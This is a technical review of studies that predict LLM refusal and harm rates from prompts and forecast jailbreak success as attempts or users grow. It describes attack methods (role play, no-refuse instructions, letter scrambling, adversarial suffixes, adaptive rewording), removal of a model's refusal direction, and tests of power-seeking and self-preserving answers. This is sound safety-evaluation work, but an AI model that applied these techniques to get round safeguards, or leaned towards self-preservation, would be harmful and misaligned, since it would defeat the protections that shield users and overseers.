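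## How well harmful responses have been predicted from the prompt

Few researchers have tried to predict harm rates directly. Most have predicted something related, such as whether a model refuses, whether a single response is harmful, or how harmful people consider a request. Their results still indicate which prompt features are useful for prediction and how much the outcome depends on the model.

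### Predicting refusals in 2023

In an early attempt, *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) sent ChatGPT 10,000 questions from Quora, many meant to shock or offend, and used a classifier to label each answer as compliance or refusal. They then trained models to predict that label from the question alone. The best one, based on the language model BERT, was right on 76% of 985 other questions whose answers they had labelled by hand. A logistic regression on words and short phrases reached 74%.

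ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones. The test set had about 400 sincere and 600 insincere questions, so always predicting compliance would have been right about 69% of the time. That is a better baseline for this result than 50%, and using the text of the question improved on it by about 7 percentage points.

Reuter and Schulze also defined refusal more broadly than usual. Of the 646 refusals in all their hand-labelled data, 276 were responses that answered a milder question or contradicted the premise. They expected ChatGPT's randomness to limit the accuracy of any predictor, and suggested asking each question several times and predicting the probability of refusal instead.

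### Harmful prompts and harmful responses

The largest dataset is in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. Seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families each answered the same 6,000 prompts once. A language-model judge classified 1,535 of the 41,944 usable responses (3.7%) as harmful. The prompts came from four public collections with malicious or benign labels, and 53% were labelled malicious.

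The paper reports that the prompt labels and the verdicts on the responses agreed only 50.5% of the time, about as often as coin flips would. But this agreement rate also implies that roughly 97% of the harmful responses came from malicious prompts. Only about 7% of the responses to malicious prompts were harmful, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% for benign prompts. The label is therefore good at identifying prompts that are very unlikely to cause harm but poor at identifying those that will.

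Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of "malicious". About 2,660 of the 3,180 malicious prompts are prompt injections, which try to override a system's instructions. A model can follow such a prompt without writing anything harmful.

The harmful responses came from 509 prompts. Exactly one model failed on 159 of these prompts, and all seven failed on 18. According to the paper, harmful outputs are often specific to one model. Harm rates ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B, and all three Gemma models failed on 43 prompts where none of the other four did.

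However, the counts also show that the models largely failed on the same prompts. If every model had failed independently on 3.7% of prompts, about 1,380 prompts would have drawn at least one harmful response, and almost none would have drawn seven. The published counts imply that when one model gave a harmful response to a prompt, another model chosen at random did too at least 46% of the time. This agrees with the earlier finding that a prompt's average harm rate on other models predicts harm better than an item response model does.

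Some of this agreement may come from the judge, which could make the same error on a prompt seven times. Two people checked 1,050 of the responses. The reported agreement rates imply that one of them agreed with 138 of the judge's 163 harmful verdicts and the other with 94.

The prompt was a much weaker predictor in a second dataset. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) used 1,250 prompts that annotators wrote to cover four kinds of harm (sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence) at four levels of severity. Either GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt once, and people rated the prompt and the response on the same scale from 0 (safe) to 3 (high).

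| Prompt | Response less severe | Equally severe | More severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | – | 364 | 32 | 396 |
| Harmful | 763 | 83 | 8 | 854 |
| All | 763 (61%) | 447 (36%) | 40 (3%) | 1,250 |

Most of the 36% of responses that were as severe as the prompt were safe answers to safe prompts. Responses were less severe than the prompt for 89% of harmful prompts.

Hu and colleagues also used the prompt's severity rating as a predictor, flagging every prompt rated above 0. This rule caught 77.3% of the harmful responses, but only 12.8% of the flagged prompts had drawn one, barely above the 11.3% rate for the whole dataset. Even the prompts rated safe drew a harmful response 8% of the time.

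The two datasets differ partly because they define harm differently. Hu and colleagues counted any response with a severity above 0 as harmful, and 29 of the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts were at the lowest harmful level. In the seven-model dataset, the judge checked whether the response complied with a malicious intent, and a benign prompt can hardly elicit such a response. A prompt feature can therefore look very useful or nearly useless depending on the judge's instructions.

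Topic was a better predictor in the data of Hu and colleagues. A quarter of the harmful sexual prompts (47 of 189) drew a harmful sexual response, while the share for the other three kinds of harm was between 7% and 11%. Sexual content also had the highest share, 27%, when six models answered 600 public prompts. The second result is weak evidence because a GPT-5 grader supplied the labels. When Hu and colleagues tested this grader on human-labelled responses, only 23% of the responses it marked as harmful were harmful, and it found 48% of the harmful cases.

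### The prompt alone and the start of the response

The seven-model study also trained classifiers to predict whether a response would be harmful. It scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average share of flagged responses that are harmful as the threshold for flagging is lowered to catch more of the harmful ones. Random guessing would score about 0.036 on the test set, the share of responses that were harmful. The researchers trained five classifiers on prompts together with the full responses, then tested them on 1,000 new prompts, with and without the responses.

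| Classifier | Prompt only, before training | Prompt only, after training | Prompt and response, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.071 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| WildGuard | 0.041 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.037 | 0.052 | 0.885 |

Four of the five classifiers did more than ten times as well as guessing when given only the prompt. They caught 59% to 67% of the harmful responses, and slightly under half of the responses they flagged were harmful. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, had learned to rely almost entirely on the response, so it was the best classifier when given the response but nearly useless without it.

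The prompt-only scores probably understate how well harmful responses can be predicted from the prompt, because no classifier in the study was trained on prompts alone. But they may overstate it for new kinds of prompt. The classifiers were tested on new prompts from the same four collections used in training, and the test didn't hold out whole families or attack types.

An ideal classifier that reads only the prompt could predict at most how many of the seven models failed on it, not which ones. Based on the published counts, its AUPRC would be between about 0.6 and 0.8. The best prompt-only score, 0.510, is therefore closer to the limit than a comparison with a perfect score of 1 would suggest.

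Adding the response raised the AUPRC of four of the classifiers by 0.19 to 0.31. With only the first 30% of the response, all five reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they had with the full response, and four of them got most of their gain from the first 10%. Llama Guard 3's AUPRC rose from 0.05 to about 0.78 with the first 30%.

The reason the opening helps so much is clearest from a definition in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which describes a method for stopping harmful responses while the model is still writing. Its target is

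V(x, y₁…y_t) = expected harm score of the finished response, given the prompt x and the first t tokens

If the judge returns only 0 or 1, V equals the harm rate θ before the first token. Each new token then moves V towards 0 or 1. Suppose a prompt has a harm rate of 40% and the model either starts with an apology and refuses or starts with a list of steps and complies. After a few tokens, V is near 0 for about 60% of responses and near 1 for the rest, but its average is still 40%.

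The start of a response predicts the outcome of that attempt, so an operator can use it to stop a response that is becoming harmful. It can't help forecast θ because it is not a feature of the prompt.

### Human ratings of the prompt

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate each of 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They generated the prompts with a language model and selected mostly borderline cases. Other models then scored each prompt on 64 features, including the types of harmful action it might lead to, the possible effects and the human values involved.

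A linear regression with a random intercept for each rater kept 42 of these features, which explained 27% of the variance in the ratings. Prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime received higher ratings, and those involving psychological or social harm received lower ones, holding the other features constant.

The 27% probably overstates how well the features would predict ratings of new prompts. The regression covered only 150 prompts and had no random effect for the prompt. On average, 42 features chosen at random would explain about 28% of the variance in 150 prompts' mean ratings. However, the raters disagreed with one another, which limits the variance that any feature of the prompt could explain.

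These ratings are not harm rates, because no model answered the prompts. Li and colleagues chose to rate prompts partly because such ratings, unlike harm rates, do not depend on any model. Like a guard model's score, a rating could still be a useful feature for predicting harm rates, but the analyst would have to estimate its weight from sampled responses.

### Features whose effects differ between models

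A small change of wording can affect a prompt's refusal rate as much as its topic does. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, estimated each prompt's refusal rate by drawing ten responses per prompt from eight models. Adding one unrelated word associated with harm to the end of each of 130 harmful prompts raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse, replacing one word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word that the method had identified as unimportant changed the rate by at most 2 points.

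Topic labels and prompt length would barely reflect such changes. The effects of words also carried over only partly between models. The researchers used each model's internal activations to rank words by their expected effect on refusal. The rankings for seven models correlated at 0.36 to 0.76 with the ranking for the eighth, Qwen3.5-4B. For five of those seven models, the model's own ranking predicted the change in refusals on 40 test words better than Qwen3.5-4B's ranking did.

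The type of task matters too. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studied refusals of harmless tasks. When the models had to judge whether a text was offensive, they refused more often if the instructions didn't insist on an answer, and five of them then refused between 40% and 74% of the time. When the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the wording of the instructions hardly changed the refusal rates.

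*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* found that role play, telling the model not to refuse, and strategic framing made attacks more successful. The effect of the prompt's modality (for example, whether it included an image) depended on the model. In the paper's mixed-effects model, the odds ratio for modality was lower than the reference model's by a factor of about 3 for Claude 3.5, 9 for Pixtral 12B and 30 for Qwen VL Plus. A predictor that used the same modality coefficient for every model would be badly wrong for at least some of them.

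Models also differ in how predictable they are overall. To study whether refusals drive users away, Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used conversation logs from 15 deployed models and predicted refusals from an embedding of the user's first message and a moderation score. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the messages that the moderation system considered risky, and its predicted probability of refusal was above 90% for nearly half of them. Vicuna-13b refused about a quarter of its risky messages, and some identical messages were refused in one conversation and answered in another. In the largest datasets, Kireyev found hundreds of pairs of nearly identical messages with opposite outcomes. When the messages in such a pair are exactly identical, a predictor that uses only the message can't get both outcomes right.

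### Predicting a new model from similar models

The other approach is to predict a new model's results from those of similar models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* sends a few of its test prompts to the new model, embeds the answers, and measures their distance from other models' answers to the same prompts. It then estimates the new model's attack success rate from the known rates of the models with the most similar answers. This rate is an average over all the test prompts, so the method predicts a model's overall susceptibility, not the harm rate of any particular prompt.

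The researchers repeatedly split 79 models at random into 50 for training and 29 for testing. The simplest baselines were the average success rate of all the training models and the average for models from the same provider. They also compared the method with the success rate on the few prompts sent to the new model and with a one-parameter item response model.

With five prompts, combining behavioural similarity with both of these estimates gave an average error of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for the item response model alone. With 50 prompts, similarity and the direct success rate together identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an AUPRC of 0.94, where guessing would score about 0.25. These figures are based on a judge that looks for refusal phrases, but the methods ranked similarly when a language model was the judge.

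Similarity helped most when there was very little data. The combined estimate gave the direct success rate a weight of 17% with one prompt and 84% with 50. Harmless prompts measured similarity about as well as a typical category of harmful prompts, so an evaluator may be able to get a first estimate without sending any harmful requests. Random splits leave other models from the same provider in the training data, which makes the task easier than predicting a new provider's first model.

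This kind of estimate could supply the model intercept in a predictor of per-prompt harm rates, but it could not replace the prompt features.

### Single attempts and repeated attempts

The studies that predicted an outcome for individual prompts differ in how often they sampled each one.

| Study | Outcome | Attempts per prompt and model | Prediction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuter and Schulze | refusal | 1 | new prompt, known model |
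| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | harmful verdict | 1 | new prompt, known models |
| Hu and colleagues | harmful rating by people | 1 | new prompt, no fitted predictor |
| Kireyev | refusal | 1, with some repeated messages | new prompt, known model |
| Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita | refusal rate | 10 or 20 | new words and prompts, known model |

One attempt per prompt can be enough to train a predictor, because the noise in the verdicts averages out over many similar prompts. But single attempts give no estimate of the noise ceiling, and they miss most prompts with low harm rates, as Angell and colleagues showed by sampling repeatedly.

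Each model in the seven-model dataset was tried only once per prompt, so it is also unclear whether the 159 prompts on which exactly one model failed are dangerous only for that model. A prompt with a 5% harm rate on every model has a 26% chance of exactly one harmful response in seven, so about 620 such prompts would be expected to produce 159 single failures. The observed failures could therefore reflect real differences between the models, low harm rates that the models share, or a mixture. Repeating the attempts on those prompts would show which explanation is right.

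Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, came closest to predicting repeated-sampling harm rates from the prompt text. They estimated each prompt's rate from 20 attempts and trained a language model to pick the more dangerous of two prompts that made the same request. On requests left out of the training data, it chose correctly for 69% to 79% of pairs, depending on the tested model, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting the rates directly worked less well, with about 60% accuracy, which they attribute to large differences in rates between topics.

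These figures exclude pairs whose observed rates differed by less than 20 points, which are the hardest to order, and all the prompts came from one attack method. Other research in 2025 found that predictors based on a model's internal representations transferred poorly to attack types missing from their training data. A predictor of this kind could help an evaluator decide which wording of a request to test first, but it does not give calibrated harm rates and cannot compare requests on different topics.

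## Rates too low to observe and repeated attempts

The predictors in the previous section all learned from observed harmful responses, but some harm rates are so low that a test of ordinary size produces none. If a model's harm rate on a common kind of request were 1 in 10,000, a test with 1,000 attempts would produce no harmful responses about 90% of the time, but a service that handled a million of these requests a day would give about 100. Angell and colleagues sampled five models repeatedly, and even the most resistant, Olmo-3-7B, gave at least one harmful response to 18% of their requests within 10,000 attempts per request.

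Evaluators can extrapolate from a small test to more attempts on the same prompts, as when an attacker keeps trying, or to more prompts, as when a service gains users. The result for more attempts depends on the low end of the distribution of θ, where prompts take the most attempts to produce a harmful response, while the result for more prompts depends on the few most dangerous prompts, at the high end.

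### More attempts on the same prompts

A prompt is unbroken after N attempts if none of them received a harmful verdict. ASR@N is 1 minus the share of unbroken prompts. If every prompt has the same harm rate θ, that share is (1 − θ)^N, which is close to e^(−θN), so it declines exponentially with N.

If the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the unbroken share is the average of (1 − θ)^N over that distribution:

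∫ (1 − θ)^N × θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1) / B(a, b) dθ = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

In terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, the right-hand side is

[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)]

For large N the second ratio is close to N^(−a), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−a), with C = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)

The unbroken share follows a power law in the number of attempts N, so increasing N tenfold multiplies the share by 10^(−a), whether N goes from 100 to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

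The exponent *a* comes from the prompts with rates near zero. After N attempts, most prompts with rates well above 1/N have broken and most with rates well below 1/N have not, so the unbroken share is roughly proportional to the share of prompts with rates below 1/N. Near zero, the beta density is proportional to θ^(a − 1), so that share is proportional to (1/N)^a. When *a* is smaller, more prompts have rates near zero and ASR@N climbs more slowly.

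The table compares two sets of prompts with the same mean harm rate of 1%.

| Attempts per prompt | ASR@N if every prompt has a rate of 1% | ASR@N if rates follow a beta distribution with a = 0.2, b = 19.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 30% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 55% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 71% |

Differences in *a* can reverse the ranking of two attacks as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues compared an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often on a single attempt, but the random changes had the higher success rate by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%. The fitted values of *a* were 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for ADV-LLM.

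### The anchored estimator

The constant C depends on both beta parameters, and the data may determine b poorly. SABER, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, removes C by starting from an observed value. If the test made n attempts on each prompt, then 1 − ASR@n ≈ C × n^(−a), and dividing the same expression for N by this one gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a

The analyst estimates *a* by beta-binomial maximum likelihood and measures ASR@n directly in the test. Feng and colleagues have released a Python package that does this from the number of harmful verdicts and attempts for each prompt.

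Suppose 30% of prompts broke within 100 attempts and *a* is 0.2. At 1,000 attempts, the unbroken share of 70% is multiplied by 0.1^0.2 = 0.63, which leaves 44%, so ASR@1000 is about 56%. The table's exact figure for a very similar case is 55%. The two differ slightly because N^(−a) is an approximation that is less accurate when N is only 100 and b is 19.8. Feng and colleagues correct for small N by replacing N with N + b + (a − 1)/2.

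Putting the two ends of the interval for *a* into the formula gives a confidence interval for the forecast. If *a* has a standard error of 0.03, which is plausible for about 160 prompts, the forecast runs from 49% to 61%. This interval treats the observed 30% as exact. If the 160 prompts are a sample from a larger population, the 30% has a standard error of 3.6 points, which adds about 2.3 points to the standard error of the forecast.

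Solving the formula for N gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate:

N = n × ((1 − ASR@n) / (1 − target))^(1/a)

In the example, breaking 95% of the prompts would take about 54 million attempts. If *a* were 0.3 instead of 0.2, it would take about 660,000. Feng and colleagues write in one place that a small *a* makes risk grow quickly with N, but their formula implies that it makes risk grow slowly.

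### How well SABER forecast ASR@1000

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge to which they had fitted beta distributions. They made 10,000 attempts per request for each combination, which gave a reliable reference for ASR@1000. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request at random, forecast ASR@1000 from them, and repeated this five times.

Their baseline treats each observed share as the exact harm rate, so it predicts that a request with no harmful verdicts will never produce one, however many attempts are made. In the invented test, the baseline would forecast an ASR@1000 of 50%, no higher than the observed ASR@20. The anchored estimator with the maximum likelihood value of 0.19 for *a* would forecast 76%.

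| Attack, model and judge | Fitted a | ASR@1000 | Baseline forecast | Anchored forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 0.16 | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random changes, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.31 | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Random changes, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.54 | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench classifier | 0.64 | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |
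| Average error over all twelve combinations | | | 12.04 points | 1.66 points |

The paper gives its average error at N = 1,000 as 1.66 points in the abstract and 1.25 in the introduction. The abstract's figure is correct, because the twelve errors in the detailed results average 1.66. The discussion of a plot gives a third figure, 1.8, also at N = 1,000, and a baseline error of 9.4 instead of 12.04. The paper does not explain the difference.

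The average makes both methods look more accurate because five of the twelve combinations had an ASR@1000 above 98%, which leaves little room for error. On the other seven, the anchored estimator was off by 2.3 points on average and the baseline by 17.2. An error of a few points can also be large relative to the share of requests still unbroken. For Jailbreak-R1 against Llama-3.1-8B in the table, 1.3% of requests were still unbroken after 1,000 attempts, and the forecast was 3.6%.

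SABER was also accurate with only ten attempts per request. It forecast an ASR@50 of 93.05% for Jailbreak-R1 against GPT-4.1-mini, where the reference was 93.3% and the baseline gave 70.6%. From 200 attempts, it forecast that breaking 95% of requests would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases, where the true values were 484, 320 and 223. Even the longest of these forecasts extrapolated to only 2.4 times the number of attempts in the data.

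The attacks worked in all of these tests, with a lowest ASR@1000 of 72%, and Feng and colleagues did not test the most expensive frontier models. The results are therefore weak evidence about a well-defended model where attacks succeed on 2% of prompts within 100 attempts and the evaluator wants to predict the share at 100,000.

Nine of the twelve combinations passed the checks of the beta assumption, two failed and one was marginal, but these checks give only modest reassurance. Forecasts were off by 1.2 points on average for the nine that passed and by 0.5 and 2.3 points for the two that failed. The marginal case had the largest error, 6.1 points. The checks can detect a misfit only among rates that the test can measure, and forecasts for large N depend on rates below that range.

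### When the curve bends

The beta distribution always includes prompts with rates arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, a post from Harvard's Kempner Institute, work out what happens without that assumption. Written in terms of harm rates, their result for large N is

unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × (1 − θ_min)^N

Here θ_min is the lowest harm rate in the population, and ν depends on how many prompts have rates close to it. If θ_min is zero, the last factor is 1 and the power law remains, with ν equal to *a* for a beta distribution. If θ_min is above zero, the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially. If all prompts have the same rate, ν = 0 and the fall is exponential from the first attempt.

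The exponential factor can be almost invisible in a test but dominate after more attempts. If the lowest rate is 0.1%, the factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts and 0.37 after 1,000. Halder and colleagues report that, under attack, the curve for a strong model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 roughly followed a power law, while the curve for the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B bent away from one. They attribute the bend to attacks strong enough to give every prompt some chance of success. But their main experiments used Mistral-7B as the judge, and if the judge had a small false-alarm rate on every response, the curve would bend in the same way.

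Such a bend would make SABER's forecasts too low. Nine of its twelve forecasts of ASR@1000 were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues note this tendency to underestimate but do not determine its cause, so a minimum rate above zero is only one possible explanation.

### More prompts from the same source

ASR@N describes repeated attempts on one list of requests. If each attempt instead goes to a new, randomly drawn request, the chance of at least one harmful response in N attempts is 1 − (1 − m)^N, where m is the mean harm rate over the population. The mean may depend on dangerous prompts so rare that the test contains none of them.

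Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in the test. They call the probability that one response to a prompt shows a given behaviour its elicitation probability, which is the harm rate θ when the behaviour is harmful. With 1,000 test prompts, the highest θ estimates the level that 1 prompt in 1,000 exceeds. They want to estimate the level that 1 prompt in 100,000 exceeds, because a service that receives 100,000 prompts will probably get about one prompt above that level.

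The method first converts each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln θ)

The score rises with θ. It is −2.22 for a probability of 0.01%, −1.93 for 0.1% and 0.37 for 50%. Extreme-value theory says that the maximum of many random draws tends towards one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that declines exponentially. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, then for high scores

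ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = g − hψ

where g and h are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

ψ = (g + ln n) / h

Suppose, for simplicity, that the line goes through two points from a test of 1,000 prompts, in which one prompt in 100 has a harm rate above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a rate above 0.1%.

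| Number of prompts n | Harm rate that one prompt in n exceeds | ln θ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 0.01% | −9.2 |
| 1,000 (observed) | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% | −5.2 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | −3.9 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5.4% | −2.9 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the rate by the same factor, 0.75 in this example. The rate therefore rises quickly at first and then more slowly, and never passes 100%.

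The Gumbel distribution is not guaranteed to be the right one of the three. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with language model training, where loss falls as a power of the amount of computation. The choice has to be justified by how well the forecasts match outcomes.

### Forecasts against outcomes

The main experiment used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a model trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed sentence containing the answer, which they could calculate from its token probabilities without sampling. They tested two Claude models and the base versions of both. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast results for as many as 90,000, and for one quantity as many as 500,000.

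The comparison method assumes that the scores of all prompts follow a normal distribution, which makes −ln θ log-normal. It fits that distribution using the mean and standard deviation of all scores in the test, so ordinary prompts determine its forecast for the extreme ones.

| Forecast quantity | Average error, Gumbel tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the new prompts | 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (a factor of about 240) |
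| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 (a factor of about 6) | 3.7 (a factor of about 4,500) |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, with one response per prompt | 1.3 (a factor of about 20) | 2.5 (a factor of about 330) |

The Gumbel tail method is clearly more accurate than the log-normal method, especially for the share of prompts above a threshold, where a small error in the tail causes a huge error in the share. (The thresholds in that row apply to the probability of a key word within the sentence, which is much higher than that of the whole sentence.) But a typical error of a factor of 50 is still large. The forecast highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts over 10,000 new prompts, increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error from 2.15 to 1.29 powers of ten.

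The Gumbel forecast of the highest probability was too low 34% of the time and the log-normal forecast 72%. A perfect forecast would be too low about 63% of the time, rather than the half that Jones and colleagues give for an unbiased method. They forecast the level that one prompt in n exceeds, and the chance that none of n prompts exceeds it is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. The Gumbel method therefore leans further towards overestimates than the paper suggests, which is the safer direction for an evaluator.

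In a smaller experiment, closer to an ordinary red-team test, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted a response as successful if it contained the key word. The forecasts of the highest rate were off by 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of 1.5. Using the highest rate in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 powers of ten, a factor of 3. When the highest rate rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% among the new prompts, the method predicted the rise above 50% in 75% of cases. The average absolute error is 0.172 in the main text but 0.12 in the appendix, so the main text may have repeated the logarithmic error by mistake.

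They also tried the method outside misuse. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in different roles and measured how often a model picked the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Estimates of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.05 with the Gumbel tail and 0.12 with the log-normal. When they averaged over several questions, the two methods had similar errors.

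### Estimating one very small rate

Fitting the tail requires a harm rate for every test prompt, but the most informative rates may be far too low to measure by plain sampling. Jones and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the probabilities of fixed sentences, which leave out every other way of giving the same answer. To include those other responses, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing responses from a less safe version of the model and correcting for the change in model.

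If p(y) is the probability that the tested model writes response y and q(y) is the probability that the unsafe version does, then

θ = average over responses from the unsafe version of [p(y)/q(y)] × b(y)

where b(y) is the verdict, 1 or 0. The estimate is unbiased if the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the tested model can. Suppose the tested model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives one in five. If the tested model were 2,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write each of those responses, the weighted average would be 0.2 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 responses, the standard error would be 9% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million responses for the same accuracy.

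The real saving is much smaller, because the weights p(y)/q(y) differ between responses and a few of them can dominate the average. A good unsafe version writes harmful text often but otherwise stays close to the original. Angell and colleagues build theirs in four steps:

1. They feed the model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtract the average internal activations for the harmless ones from those for the harmful ones. The difference is a direction associated with refusal.
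2. They partly remove this direction from the model's activations while it writes, which makes refusals less likely.
3. They keep the result close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities, or by returning to the original model after the first few tokens.
4. They try different strengths for these settings on 10% of the requests and choose the combination that should give the least variable estimates.

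On five small open models, estimates from 1,000 responses by the unsafe version generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 by the original. Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 are enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. They also used it to look for the most dangerous rewordings of a request. With 100 ordinary attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 11% of 100 sampled requests in their original wording, and to 61% in the rewording the method had rated worst.

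The comparison cannot confirm the lowest estimates because it leaves out requests for which 10,000 ordinary responses contained no harm. By the rule of three, 10,000 refusals show only that a rate is below 3 in 10,000, and one reported estimate, for Phi-4, is 5 in a trillion. The reference is also very uncertain at 1 in 10,000, because a single harmful response in 10,000 is compatible with any rate from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000.

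Importance sampling also requires the model's weights, so an outside evaluator cannot use it on a model available only through an API. The evaluator must also build the unsafe version and calculate every response's probability under both models, and the judge still has to evaluate every response.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the risk from new prompts. If F(t) is the share of test prompts with harm rates of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a harm rate above t is 1 − F(t)^n. They calculated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded prompts and accurately predicted the results for the other 70%. But the split was random and each request had 25 wordings, so nearly every request appeared on both sides, and the test shows only that the method works for new wordings of known requests. Without a fitted tail, the formula also gives a probability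 of zero for any rate above the highest one among the test prompts. Angell and colleagues suggest combining these estimates with the Gumbel fit, which would remove that limit.

### Conditions that break the forecasts

Both extrapolations assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Feng and colleagues warn that *a* and *b* describe one set of requests under one attack, model and judge. Randomly removing half the requests raised SABER's average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, but the remaining requests still came from the same population. Jones and colleagues did not study shifted populations either. Suppose one real prompt in 10,000 belongs to a type with a harm rate of 50%. A test of 1,000 prompts would have about a 90% chance of including none of that type, and a line fitted to the other prompts would carry no information about it. In the earlier example,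 the forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be 2.1%, although about ten of those prompts would have a rate of 50%.

Prompts that can never draw harm affect only the forecasts for more attempts. In the worked case, SABER forecast an ASR@1000 of 56%. If 60% of the prompts had a rate of exactly zero, ASR@N could never exceed 40%. A zero-inflated model allows for such prompts, but a short test can hardly determine their share. The extreme-value forecast uses only the ten highest scores, so prompts with a rate of zero do not affect it. The log-normal method cannot use a prompt with an observed rate of zero, so Jones and colleagues had to drop the method from the experiment with repeated sampling.

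False alarms by the judge distort both forecasts. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, and the 30% in the worked case includes those errors. False alarms alone would flag 10% of prompts within 100 attempts and 63% within 1,000. If the share of prompts with no truly harmful response shrinks as N^(−0.2), the measured ASR@1000 would be about 82% and the true one about 51%, while the forecast is 56%. In the forecast for more prompts, the error comes from a few prompts whose harmless answers the judge flags repeatedly, because their scores would be among the ten highest, which determine the line.

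Judge errors distort very small rates the most. If the true rate is 1 in a million and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 10,000, about 99% of the harmful verdicts are wrong, and importance sampling would give a precise estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate instead of the harm rate. To show with 95% confidence that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 labelled harmless responses with no false alarms. The fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues used avoid this problem because they don't require a judge.

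The forecasts also fail if attackers adapt, and even simple changes of tactics matter. The original wording of the question about xenophobic attitudes had a harm rate of 2 in 10,000 on Qwen2.5-7B, so 1,000 attempts with it would succeed at least once only 18% of the time. An attacker who instead made 40 attempts with each of the 25 rewordings would almost certainly succeed, because the worst rewording has a rate of 45%. SABER's tests partly cover this, since the attacks produced a new version of the prompt at every attempt, but none of them used the model's earlier replies to choose the next version. An evaluator who expects attackers to do so can count each adaptive session as one attempt. If each session starts afresh, the sessions are independent and the formulas for ASR@N apply to the number of sessions.
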